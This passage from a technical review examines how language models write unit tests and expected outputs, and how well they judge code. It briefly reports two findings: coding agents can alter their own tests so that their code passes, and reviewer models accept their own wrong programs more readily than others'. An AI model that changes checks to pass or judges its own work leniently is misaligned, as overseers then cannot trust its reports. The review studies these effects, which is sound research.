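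The rate may be low partly because the agent can change its tests. When Yu and colleagues froze the tests after the first draft, success fell by at least 6 percentage points with GPT-5-mini, 9 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2 with a smaller Qwen model. An agent facing a frozen wrong test must either fail it or write wrong code. But the full agent also adds stronger tests as it works, so wrong tests don't account for the whole difference.

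Writing tests first did not improve the code much by itself. On 224 programming problems from LeetCode, removing the prompt's instruction to write tests lowered the success rate by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The better reason to write tests first is to keep the code from influencing them.

A capable model can also reject a wrong test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes an experiment in which a builder model received reports of failing tests and could dispute any that contradicted the specification. Many reports were false, but none of the builder's correct programs became incorrect. Most of the false reports were easy to dispute because they came from a fault in the test harness that produced the same error on every program. The builder noticed this in at least one case and left its code alone. A plausible but wrong expected output, like "1h 0m 0s", would be harder to dispute.

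### Separate contexts and different models

Writing the code and the tests in separate contexts prevents the model from copying one into the other. Without this separation, an agent's own tests can be poor evidence that its code is right. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build features in stages, when the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. In a comparison that matched stages by task, the rate was 52.9% when the agent's tests passed and 47.9% when they failed.

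*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared having GPT-3.5-turbo write code and then tests in one conversation with using a separate test designer that never saw the code. With the separate designer, the accuracy of the tests' expected outputs rose from 61.0% to 87.8% on HumanEval and from 51.8% to 89.9% on MBPP. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from separation, because the test designer also had its own carefully written prompt, which asked for basic, edge and large-scale cases. Two other methods that used the same model to write code and tests together reached 47.0% and 67.1% on HumanEval, which suggests that prompts can matter a lot.

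Sion and April ran a more careful test and registered their main hypotheses in advance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services and wrote tests for them. The same model then wrote further tests in a fresh context, first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. The researchers ran all the tests on versions of the services with 46 deliberately inserted faults. The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, the fresh-context tests from the specification alone 90.6%, and the full fresh-context set 95.4%. In the registered comparison, the full fresh-context set did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults, did worse on 1, and tied on 34.

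But the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so its tests had no bugs to copy. They missed faults because they left some behaviour untested. For example, the builder correctly made the keys that prevent duplicate payments specific to each user, but never tested what happened when the same user started a new session. Producing the full set from the fresh context also used about 126,000 tokens per run on top of the building phase, and the model received altered versions of the program that its tests had missed. The experiment shows that a second, independent attempt at testing finds more faults, but not that separation stops errors from spreading.

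Results are much worse when the program being tested is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten recent models to review pairs of programs, one wrong and one correct, that the same model had written for the same request. Each review took place in a fresh environment where the reviewer could read the code and run its own tests. The reviewer's tests failed the wrong program and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer.

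Several reviewers were also more lenient towards their own programs, although nothing identified the author. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of those by other models. Three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of those by other models. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier reasoning, but the same model may still misread the request in the same way. The reviewers could see the code, so the experiment can't show how much of this leniency would remain if the code were hidden.

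Results in *Coding Triangle* (2025) also suggest that a model's expected outputs often share the mistakes in its code. Models' solutions passed the models' own tests up to 40 points more often than the true tests. When the models generated random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the gap was at most 5 points. The inputs differed between the two conditions, so the smaller gap may be partly due to the inputs.

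There is little evidence that using a different model to write the tests helps. When Sion and April had GPT-5.5 write them, detection was 85.1%, the same as with the builder's own tests and about ten points lower than when the builder's model wrote the tests in a fresh context. They tried only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may simply be a weaker tester. A fairer comparison would swap the roles, as *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) does with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In Cuadron and Gupta's data, the three GPT models were stricter with other models' code but not clearly better at judging it. They rejected more wrong programs when another model had written them, but they also rejected 45% to 61% of the other models' correct programs, compared with 14% to 34% of their own.

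Different models can also make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 programs that coding agents had written for the same specification. It found 429 cases in which programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The pattern held across agents and programming languages, and the researchers traced the faults to a few weaknesses in the specification. Tests written from that specification could easily have been wrong in the same places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that one has to measure how independent a given pair of models is and can't infer it from their separate roles or owners.

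A person can fix weaknesses in a specification, and a fresh context can help find them. When Sion and April's tester worked from the specification alone, it raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points undecided in one service, including whether text matching should ignore case for letters outside the basic Latin alphabet. The tester asked about that point in four of five runs, and the builder never did. Someone who knows the requirements can answer such a question before any model has to guess an expected output.

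## Predicting expected outputs from the specification

A model that works from the specification alone has to predict what a correct program would return for a particular input, usually without running any code. It writes the expected value in the assertion from left to right, one token at a time. If a test adds two long numbers, the model has to write the leading digits first, even though they depend on carries from later digits. A model that reasons before answering can write out the intermediate steps first, while one that answers directly has to produce the value without them.

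A model that knows the rule can still misapply it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave three small Qwen2.5 models lists of 15 words and asked for every word that fit a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The models' F1 scores were between 0.26 and 0.48, where 1 means an answer contains all the right words and no others. When the same models wrote the rule as a Python function and the researchers ran it on the same lists, the scores rose to about 0.98 or higher. The smallest model lost many points by naming words that weren't in the list, but the largest rarely did this and still scored below 0.5. Writing a unit test is more like picking out the words than writing the function, because each assertion applies the rule to one case.

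### Four causes of a wrong expected output

The simplest cause is a calculation error. HumanEval includes a function called `rescale_to_unit`, which rescales a list of numbers so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. For the list 2, 5, 9, the middle number becomes (5 − 2)/(9 − 2) = 3/7, or about 0.428571. A model may interpret the task correctly and still write 0.43, or divide by 9 instead of 7. A test that compares exact values will then fail every correct program.

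A model can also misread a requirement. Another HumanEval function checks whether any two numbers in a list are "closer to each other than given threshold". For the numbers 1 and 3 and a threshold of 2, the answer is false, because the distance equals the threshold. A model that takes "closer than" to mean "no farther apart than" will expect true despite correct arithmetic, and will repeat the mistake whenever the answer depends on a distance equal to the threshold. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), which uses this function as an example, notes that models sometimes oversimplify a specification or invent one.

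Some specifications are ambiguous, so even a careful reader can't be sure of the expected output. For example, one of the business requirements that Ma gave to models is for choosing a number type from the count of decimal digits. The thresholds are vaguely worded, so two people could reasonably pick different ones and write different expected outputs.

Finally, the input may be invalid, in which case no output is right. The docstring of `rescale_to_unit` requires at least two numbers but doesn't require them to differ. If every number is 3, the smallest is also the largest and would have to become both 0 and 1. The reference implementation divides by zero. The specification doesn't support a test that expects a list of zeros, even though such a test looks reasonable.

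These causes can overlap. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* describes tests that a Qwen model wrote for a function that splits a string into groups of parentheses. The docstring doesn't mention malformed strings, but the tests check that the function raises a `ValueError` for them, so the model both chose an invalid input and invented a requirement.

In other cases, the cause of the wrong expected output isn't clear from the test. The HumanEval function `can_arrange` returns the largest index at which an element is smaller than the one before it. In the self-debugging study, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o wrote a test for this function that expected 1 when the right answer was 4. For a list such as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, a model would get 1 by looking for the first such index instead of the last. GPT-4o may have misread "largest", or it may have understood the task but stopped counting too early.

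### Which causes are most common

Wrong expected outputs are much more common than invalid inputs, at least on short exercises. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from descriptions and traced each wrong test by hand to its input or its expected output. The output was at fault in 80% to 91% of the wrong tests on six benchmarks, and on a seventh no errors came from the input. This breakdown doesn't separate slips from misread or ambiguous descriptions.

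In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Qwen2.5-14B wrote one test suite for each of the 164 HumanEval problems. The reference implementation passed 34 suites, failed an assertion in 115 and crashed in 15. Replacing each wrong expected value with the reference's output raised the share of suites that the reference passed from 21% to 69%. The remaining 31% all required an error for some input that the specification never mentions, which gives some idea of how often models invent requirements. The corrected suites rejected about 95% of incorrect programs, so the model had chosen useful inputs and its mistakes were mostly in the expected outputs.

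Failed assertions were also the most common error in Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025), *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*. The researchers ran tests by GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3 on HumanEval's own solutions and counted 151 errors, of which 98 were failed assertions. Most of the others were faults such as bad indentation or missing names. Judging by the shares reported for each model, about 41 of the failed assertions came from prompts with only a description and 57 from prompts with only the code. The models therefore wrote wrong expected outputs even when they were given correct code, probably because working out what code returns without running it is also error-prone. The paper's percentages for individual models, such as 6% for GPT-4o with descriptions, are shares of all 151 errors, not failure rates.

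Invalid inputs matter more in programming contests, where a problem statement may set many conditions on the input. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, collected inputs on which one accepted program produced an output but at least one other accepted program failed or disagreed. Two doctoral students judged whether a sample of 300 were valid, using only the problem statements. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimate that both students would call 94% of such inputs invalid and 4% valid. Disagreement between accepted programs therefore usually means that the input is invalid. The study doesn't show how often models write invalid inputs, because the sample contained only inputs that had caused disagreement.

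### Accuracy of single tests and whole suites

Chen and colleagues measured the correctness of inputs, outputs and suites separately. Four models from 2024 wrote ten tests for each problem from its description. The researchers checked the inputs with program contracts, which are assertions that state the conditions for a valid input. They then ran the reference implementation on each valid input and compared its output with the expected one. A suite counted as correct only if every output was correct. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the expected share of fully correct suites if errors were independent.

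| Model | Problems | Valid inputs | Correct outputs | Correct suites | Correct suites if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 97.6% | 89.8% | 59.1% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 97.7% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | HumanEval | 94.5% | 84.7% | 49.4% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval | 97.2% | 84.9% | 44.5% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 94.8% | 85.6% | 58.7% | 21% |
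| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MBPP | 95.8% | 87.4% | 58.5% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | MBPP | 90.8% | 82.1% | 51.9% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MBPP | 94.4% | 77.3% | 44.4% | 8% |

Between 91% and 98% of inputs were valid, and between 77% and 90% of the outputs for those valid inputs were correct. The share of all tests with both a valid input and a correct output was therefore a little lower, at about 88% for GPT-4o on HumanEval and 73% for the Qwen model on MBPP.

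Even an accuracy of 90% is a problem when a program has to pass every test, because a single wrong expected output makes a correct program fail. If each expected output is correct with probability p and errors are independent, a suite of n tests is fully correct with probability pⁿ. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, with an accuracy of 89.8% and ten tests per suite, this is 0.898¹⁰, or about 34%. The actual figure was 59%, much higher than this estimate, but a correct program would still fail about four suites in ten.

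The gap widens with longer suites. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per HumanEval problem instead of ten, its output accuracy fell to 86.0%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a larger number of difficult edge cases. At that accuracy, independent errors would leave only 5% of suites fully correct, but 48% were. Many of the new errors fell in problems that already had some, so doubling the number of tests made fewer additional suites incorrect than one might expect.

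The errors cluster in certain problems. With ten tests per problem, GPT-4o gave at least one wrong output in 41% of the problems on both HumanEval and MBPP. In those problems, about a quarter of its outputs were wrong on HumanEval and about a third on MBPP.

This probably has two causes. Some problems need more calculation than others, so a model will make more slips in them even if each slip is independent. A model can also misread a problem once and repeat the mistake in several tests. A misreading that affected every input would make nearly the whole suite wrong, which seems to have been uncommon, judging by the averages. But many misreadings, like the one about the threshold, matter only for certain inputs. We can't tell from the published averages how much each cause contributes.

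### What clustering means for voting

Correcting outputs by voting removes occasional slips but makes a common misreading look more certain, because voting favors whichever answer the model usually gives. In the simplest version, the model predicts the output for the same input several times and we keep the most common answer. If a model is right 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts will be right about 90% of the time. But if it has misread the requirement, so that it gives the right answer 25% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority will be right only about 10% of the time.

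Average accuracy doesn't show how much majority voting will help. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on every test, a majority of five independent attempts will be right 99% of the time. If it is always right on nine tests out of ten and always wrong on the tenth, its average is also 90%, but voting changes nothing. Clustered errors suggest that the 99% figure may be too optimistic. Measuring the benefit of voting requires sampling several answers to the same inputs and comparing them with a reference.

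A more elaborate method is to vote among programs. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, describes a technique that runs several variants of a program and takes the most frequent output among those that disagree with the program under test. This avoids arithmetic slips because the computer does the calculation. But variants written by one model may all contain the same misreading of the specification, and the 48 agent-written programs discussed above showed that different models can share mistakes too. The survey also warns that a written chain of thought doesn't guarantee a correct oracle. A model can explain its reasoning clearly and calculate correctly but still get the wrong output because it misread the specification.

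### What clustering means for discarding problems

Someone who builds a training set could instead discard every problem whose suite contains a wrong output. Wrong outputs cluster in certain suites, so this removes fewer problems than it would if errors were independent. With GPT-4o's HumanEval suites, it would remove 41% of the problems, compared with 66% for independent errors at the same accuracy per test.

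Discarding the affected problems would still remove mostly correct tests, since those problems had about three correct outputs for every wrong one. If the affected problems tend to be the hard ones, as seems likely, the remaining set would also be too easy. Removing only the wrong tests would avoid both drawbacks, provided that someone can identify them.

The affected problems are hard to identify without a reference. Different outputs across repeated attempts suggest a slip or an ambiguous specification. Repeated attempts won't reveal a misreading that the model makes every time, so a test suite can be wrong even when all the attempts agree.

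Because errors cluster, a person with limited time who finds one wrong output has reason to check the rest of that suite before moving on to one with no known errors. In GPT-4o's HumanEval suites, a randomly chosen output had a 10% chance of being wrong. If another output for the same problem was known to be wrong, the chance was at least 17%, and probably higher because some suites contained many more errors than others.

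### Oracles from business requirements

A model can avoid doing the calculation itself by writing an oracle as code. Ma used this approach with ten real bugs from Lang, a Java project in the Defects4J collection. Five models received a business requirement and a method signature, and wrote an oracle in Java. The researchers wrote their own oracle from each requirement and compared it with the models' oracles on a set of test cases. Average accuracy, excluding oracles that didn't compile, ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3.

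Many errors remained even though the computer did the arithmetic, and most of them probably came from misread requirements or faulty logic. Accuracy was in the same broad range as when models predicted outputs directly. This similarity doesn't show that writing code has no benefit, because the models and tasks were different and the requirements in Ma's study were deliberately vague about details.

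Difficulty varied greatly between bugs. Every model handled a bug about time zones perfectly, but none did well on one about choosing a number type from the count of decimal digits, where F1 scores against the system's behaviour were between 0.20 and 0.55. Yet ChatGPT 5.1, which rated all the requirements from 1 to 5, gave both of these 4 for ambiguity and 4 for technical difficulty. The models also made mistakes on the requirement rated least ambiguous, which concerned whitespace, with F1 scores from 0.40 to 0.85.

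Across the ten bugs, correlations between ambiguity and accuracy ranged from −0.36 to 0.03, and none differed clearly from zero. With only ten bugs, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The ratings also came from a single model. Ma suggests that familiarity from training and the exact behaviour required may matter more than how clearly the requirement reads. A requirement that looks clear is not enough evidence that the oracle will be right.

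### Asking a model to check the answer

Another possible safeguard is to show a model a finished test and ask whether it is correct. *Coding Triangle* tests this on problems from the contest site AtCoder. The reasoning model QwQ-32B judged official test cases correctly up to 90% of the time, with similar accuracy on easy and hard problems. But every official case is correct, so a model that approved everything would score 100%. The result shows that QwQ-32B didn't wrongly reject many tests, but the experiment didn't measure whether it could find an incorrect one.

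The models' own tests were a better trial because some of them were wrong. The models recognised some of the errors, but most of their misjudgements came from accepting wrong tests. We would expect this if a model misreads the specification in the same way when it writes a test and when it judges it. The experiment also excluded tests longer than 200 characters, so it doesn't cover long inputs, where slips may be more common.

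In their main evaluation of test generation, the researchers used the official solution to compute expected outputs rather than taking them from the models. They state that most input-output pairs that models write directly are incorrect.

### Evidence from newer models

Chen and colleagues measured models from 2024, so their rates may not hold for current models. Newer results use different measures, and most come from small models or from models with reasoning switched off.

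*Judging Is Not Enumerating* tested the strongest models here, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. Each model wrote HumanEval test suites from docstrings, and the suites were run on 1,560 correct programs. With reasoning off, Opus 4.8's suites accepted 44% of the programs and GPT-5.1's accepted 36%. On a smaller set of 80 problems, a low level of reasoning raised Opus 4.8's acceptance rate from 49% to 79%. GPT-5.1's rate went from 39% to 32%, but the uncertainty is large enough that this may not be a real decline.

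These results do not show that the models are worse than GPT-4o, whose suites were fully correct for 59% of HumanEval problems. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten tests and scored outputs only for valid inputs. In the newer experiment, the researchers asked for a "thorough" suite of no fixed length, and a single invalid input or invented error could make a suite reject every correct program. They also limited each answer to 900 tokens. If the limit cut off a suite so that it could not run, the suite would count as rejecting every program.

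The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Across four versions of the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B's test suites accepted between 29% and 51% of correct programs. A difference this large between two studies could therefore come from their prompts alone.

Reasoning helped more reliably when the rule was explicit. On the word lists, it raised GPT-5.1's F1 score from 0.67 to 0.98 and Opus 4.8's from 0.88 to 0.96. A model that reasons can check the words one by one. A docstring often leaves part of the rule unstated, and extra reasoning may lead a model to add its own requirements. The researchers suspect this happened with GPT-5.1, but their results don't establish it.

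Contest problems were much harder for the small models that Liang and colleagues tested. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off received each problem statement with up to three examples and wrote up to three tests. A panel of accepted programs then ran the test inputs. When all the programs produced the same output, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's expected output matched it 44% of the time on one set of problems and 28% on another, while Qwen3.5-9B's matched it 59% and 50% of the time.

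In 2.5% to 11.5% of attempts, the panel confirmed every test in the suite. These percentages can't be compared with the suite accuracy in the table, because here an invalid input also counted against a suite. The panel can also be wrong, since accepted programs can share a mistake.

The improvement in Opus 4.8 suggests that a strong model can avoid many wrong expected outputs if it can reason for long enough, and stronger models have come out since. But given the result for GPT-5.1, we shouldn't assume that reasoning alone will fix the problem. Before relying on tests from a current model, it makes sense to try it on similar problems that have a reference implementation, using the intended prompt and reasoning settings.

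## Choosing inputs that expose bugs without losing the right answer

As the leap-year example showed, a correct test catches a bug only if the faulty program returns the wrong output for the test's input. Such inputs are often unusual cases, whose correct outputs are hard to predict.

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should return the next palindrome (a number that reads the same in both directions) after a given number. The faulty version works only for multiples of 10. A test that expects 121 for the input 120 is correct but does not expose the bug, because the faulty program also returns 121. The input 123 does expose the bug, and the right answer is 131. If a model chooses 123 but expects 132, its input can expose the bug, but every correct program will fail its test.

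They measure the two skills separately and together. For a test with input x and expected output y, f(x) is the output of the reference implementation and g(x) is the output of the faulty program.

- The attack rate is the share of tests for which g(x) ≠ f(x), whatever the test expects.
- Output accuracy is the share for which y = f(x).
- The joint rate is the share for which both hold, so it counts the fault-revealing tests.

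Dividing the joint rate by the attack rate gives the accuracy on exposing inputs, which is how often a model's expected output was also correct when its input exposed a bug.

### Asking for a test that fails

Prasad and colleagues built a set of 170 Python programs with subtle bugs. They had several small models write 16 solutions per problem in MBPP+, a version of the MBPP exercises with many more tests. They kept wrong solutions that passed between 50% and 95% of the trusted tests, and picked one at random for each problem. On average, the chosen programs pass 75% of the tests.

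They then asked models for tests in two ways. For a "random" test, the model gets the task description and is not asked to make a program fail. For a "prompted" test, the model also gets the faulty program, is told that it is wrong, and is asked for a test that the program fails. Each cell of the table gives the percentage for random tests, then for prompted tests. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

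| Model | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint rate | Accuracy on exposing inputs | Accuracy on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.0 → 38.0 | 46.9 → 37.1 | 10.2 → 11.5 | 33 → 30 | 53 → 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 → 40.6 | 39.8 → 26.9 | 9.0 → 9.6 | 41 → 24 | 39 → 29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3 → 39.8 | 57.3 → 40.8 | 13.5 → 14.7 | 52 → 37 | 59 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.3 → 52.0 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 11.4 → 29.4 | 45 → 57 | 48 → 40 |
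| GPT-4o | 23.9 → 54.5 | 57.3 → 60.4 | 17.3 → 33.3 | 72 → 61 | 53 → 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 → 54.3 | 63.5 → 58.0 | 17.8 → 33.3 | 73 → 61 | 60 → 54 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, asking for a failing test raised the attack rate by 13.5 points but lowered output accuracy by 16.5 points. The joint rate hardly changed. Over three runs, the model wrote 75 fault-revealing tests out of 510, compared with 69 without that request. The two Llama models gained just as little.

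The larger models did much better. Output accuracy did not fall for Qwen2.5 32B or GPT-4o, and it fell by only 5.5 points for DeepSeek-V3. The joint rate at least roughly doubled for all three, so the request was worth making.

Even a large model faces the trade-off on some sets of bugs. Prasad and colleagues also used 158 programs with errors inserted by people, and 325 wrong MBPP+ solutions not selected for subtlety. Qwen2.5 32B's output accuracy fell from 80% to 65% on the first set and from 50% to 36% on the second. The three smaller models also lost accuracy, and the joint rate fell for all four. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were tested only on the subtle bugs. The programs with inserted errors give wrong outputs for almost all inputs, so Qwen2.5 7B's random inputs already exposed 91% of them. For such programs, looking for an unusual input exposes few additional bugs and makes the output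 harder to predict.

### Accuracy on the inputs that matter

When prompted, the three small models gave the correct output for only 24% to 37% of the bug-exposing inputs they found. The larger models were right for 57% to 61% of theirs.

GPT-4o's overall output accuracy rose slightly, but its accuracy on inputs that expose the bug fell from 72% to 61%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on these inputs fell by a similar amount, and only Qwen2.5 32B, of the six models, improved on them. Overall accuracy can hide such a drop because it includes tests that could not have caught the bug. The size of the drop is uncertain because each model's random tests included only about 120 exposing inputs.

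Nearly all of the 16.5-point fall in Qwen2.5 7B's overall accuracy came from lower accuracy both on inputs that expose bugs and on inputs that don't. If its accuracy on each kind had stayed the same and it had only chosen more exposing inputs, its overall accuracy would have fallen by about 1 point. Prasad and colleagues attribute the trade-off to difficult edge cases, but the fall did not happen simply because exposing inputs are harder than others.

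This may be because only the prompted condition shows the model the faulty code. (The prompt printed for the random condition also includes the code, but this contradicts the description of the experiment and is probably a labelling mistake.) A model may copy the code's output, as the earlier experiments on visible code found. But copying can't explain the errors on inputs that don't expose the bug, because the faulty program returns the right answer for those inputs.

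The instruction to write a failing test may itself cause some of the wrong outputs. If the chosen input doesn't expose the bug, the test can fail only by expecting a wrong output, so the instruction may lead a model to write one. About 34% of Qwen2.5 7B's prompted tests had a wrong output for an input that didn't expose the bug, more than twice the share that revealed the bug. The prompted inputs may also have been harder in general, and the published rates aren't enough to separate these explanations.

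### Training on outputs from a reference

One remedy is to train a model on difficult inputs together with their correct outputs. UTGen, the training method that Prasad and colleagues propose, builds the examples from ordinary coding data:

1. Take about 48,000 Python tasks with solutions from Tulu 3, a public training collection, and treat each solution as the reference.
2. Have the model that will be trained write two corrupted versions of each solution.
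3. Have it make five attempts at an input that breaks each corrupted version, and keep the inputs on which the two programs disagree.
4. Run the reference on each of those inputs to get the expected output.
5. Tell the model this output and have it write a step-by-step explanation of why it is right.
6. Fine-tune the model to produce the input, the explanation and the output when it sees only the task and the faulty program.

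This produced roughly 30,000 examples for each small model and nearly 70,000 for Qwen2.5 32B. On the subtle bugs, training raised Qwen2.5 7B's joint rate from 14.7% with prompting alone to 20.2%. Qwen2.5 32B's rate rose from 29.4% to 34.7%, slightly above GPT-4o's.

Most of the gain from training came from more accurate outputs. Across the four models, training raised output accuracy by 11 to 21 points over prompting, but raised the attack rate by only 1 to 4. For Qwen2.5 7B, output accuracy on inputs that expose a bug rose from 37% to 48%, so about half of those tests still expected a wrong value.

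Training requires a reference solution, although the trained model writes tests without one. A wrong reference would teach the model wrong outputs, but Tulu 3's solutions come from people or strong models and are probably mostly right. The explanations are less certain to be correct, because a model that already knows the answer can reach it by faulty steps. The third step removes every bug that the untrained model can't expose in five attempts, so the hardest bugs never enter the training data.

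### Voting on the output

A second remedy is the majority vote described earlier. Prasad and colleagues sample eight outputs with reasoning for each input, and discard the input if the most common output gets fewer than four votes. For the input 123, they would keep the test if 131 got five votes, but discard it if the votes were spread evenly over several palindromes.

To measure the benefit, they had Qwen2.5 7B repair the 325 less selected MBPP+ programs using feedback from its own tests. With tests from the trained model, 37.5% of the programs were correct after three rounds, compared with 26.2% when the vote was removed. With random tests, removing the vote lowered the figure less, from 34.8% to 30.8%. Without voting, the trained model's harder tests were therefore less useful than random ones, since an input that exposes a bug helps little if the repair aims at a wrong value.

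Voting takes a lot of computation. The procedure may try nine inputs and sample 72 outputs to obtain three tests, and it repeats this whenever a repair changes the program. The inputs it discards, those on which the model's sampled outputs disagree, are probably the difficult ones, including some that expose the bug. The experiment doesn't measure how many bug-exposing inputs are lost this way, or separate the effect of discarding from that of voting. Voting also can't correct a misreading that most of the samples share.

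### Training against harder bugs

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed set of corrupted programs with bugs that get harder to expose as the test generator improves. It trains the generator with reinforcement learning, using one reward for a correct expected output, another for a correct test that the faulty program fails, and a small formatting component of equal weight. Once the generator can write a correct test that a program fails, GPT-4o-mini writes new solutions to the same problem, and training continues with one that passes the generated test but fails the trusted ones.

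They first tried different rewards without the harder bugs. The table uses this report's terms, so their "attack rate" appears as the joint rate. The last column is again calculated.

| What the reward counts | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint rate | Accuracy on exposing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs and exposing inputs, separately | 62.6% | 44.7% | 30.1% | 48% |
| Only tests that achieve both | 47.5% | 67.7% | 29.7% | 63% |
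| All components together | 47.1% | 65.6% | 30.3% | 64% |

A separate reward for inputs that expose bugs raised the attack rate by 15 points, but the joint rate stayed at about 30%, which is the clearest evidence for the trade-off. The second and third versions are better for someone who will use the tests, because they find as many bugs with far fewer wrong expected outputs.

In the main comparison, each model wrote tests for 911 faulty solutions to contest and interview problems. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B had a joint rate of 14.4%, a 7B model trained with UTGen 16.2%, GPT-4-turbo 23.4% and ATGen's best model 37.0%. ATGen's output accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-4-turbo.

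Most of this gain came from reinforcement learning with reference solutions rather than from the harder bugs, since the same 7B model trained on a fixed set of bugs already reached 34.0%. On the hardest third of the programs, ATGen's joint rate was 21.1% and GPT-4-turbo's was 20.1%, a difference of about three tests. That comparison is a little unfair to ATGen, because Li and colleagues defined difficulty by how often ATGen's starting model, an untrained Qwen2.5 7B, could break the program. The trade-off returned when they searched longer for harder bugs. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 sampled solutions increased the attack rate by 2 points and lowered output accuracy by 3.

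GPT-4o-mini wrote the faulty programs for both training and evaluation, so the generator may have learned that model's typical mistakes. The survey by Liang and colleagues recommends freezing a trained generator and testing it on errors from other models before concluding that its skill is general.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first reward a model for any correct test that doesn't copy an example from the problem. When about 75% of its tests are correct, they switch to rewarding correct tests that a wrong program fails. They report that the first reward alone encourages trivial tests, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model that starts with the second gets almost no reward for a long time. ATGen's models did learn when rewarded only for tests that were both correct and exposed a bug, so the need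 for two stages probably depends on how capable the model is at the start.

Xu and colleagues also give a condition under which adding tests reliably helps select a correct program. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong output, and δ the joint rate for the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If tests are independent and δ > α, the chance of selecting a wrong program shrinks exponentially as tests are added. GPT-4o's prompted tests for subtle bugs would not meet this condition, because their joint rate averages 33% and 40% of their outputs are wrong. However, the condition is stricter than necessary, because it counts every wrong output, whereas only fault-enforcing tests favour the wrong program.

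### Finding the input is hard too

When expected outputs are more accurate, the choice of input becomes the main limit. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measures input choice separately from output prediction. Its benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 100,000 wrong solutions written by people. In one task, a model sees a problem and one wrong solution and writes a single input to expose the fault, without having to predict an output.

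The best of 19 models, Qwen3-32B, exposed 43.8% of the faults, while GPT-4.1 exposed 36.5%. Two experienced contestants averaged 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems. Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 52.7% on easy faults to 33.2% on hard ones, but the contestants' rate hardly changed. The model exposed about half of the faults that give a wrong answer and only about a fifth of those that exceed a time or memory limit. This gap is partly due to the prompt, which asks for a small input, because slow programs often fail only on large ones.

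In the other task, models write inputs without seeing any solution. A single input from Qwen3-32B exposed 50.8% of the wrong solutions, more than its targeted inputs did. GPT-4.1 also did better without the code, at 45.3%. The contestants exposed 56.2% without the code and 93.3% with it. The two tasks use different samples of solutions, so small differences mean little, but most of these models gained much less from reading the faulty code than people did. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) reports a similar weakness, with models often failing to break wrong Codeforces submissions even when they could see a correct solution.

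Writing many untargeted inputs was more effective than writing one targeted input. Twenty untargeted inputs from Qwen3-32B together exposed 95.7% of the wrong solutions, close to the contestants' 97.2%. Newer models may be better at targeting, but varied inputs are easy to generate and don't require showing the model the code. Each input still needs a correct expected output before it can serve as a test.

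*ACE* (2026) avoids that requirement: it has a model write only inputs, and it judges candidate programs by how they behave when run. It drops any input on which every candidate fails, assuming the input is invalid. This could also remove a valid input that is too hard for all the candidates.

### Subtle bugs in programs that already pass

The hardest bugs to expose are in programs that already pass a test suite. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that should check whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in any order but checks only whether they add up to 17. The program passes its four existing tests, though the numbers 5, 4 and 8 would expose the bug.

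TrickCatcher uses a model to write code that produces both the inputs and the expected outputs of a test. The model writes a program that generates valid inputs from the description. When the model wrote inputs directly, 40% of them were invalid. The model also uses the description and the suspect program to write several repaired versions, and the tool keeps those that pass the existing tests. It then runs the suspect program and the remaining versions on every input. If any repaired version's output differs from the suspect program's, the most common differing output becomes the expected output.

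This rule ignores every vote for the suspect program's own answer. Liu and colleagues chose it because repaired versions often keep the original bug, so an ordinary majority vote can pick the wrong output. A repaired version can also help without being fully correct. Among those that gave the right answer for a bug-revealing test, 15% to 23% were wrong on some other input.

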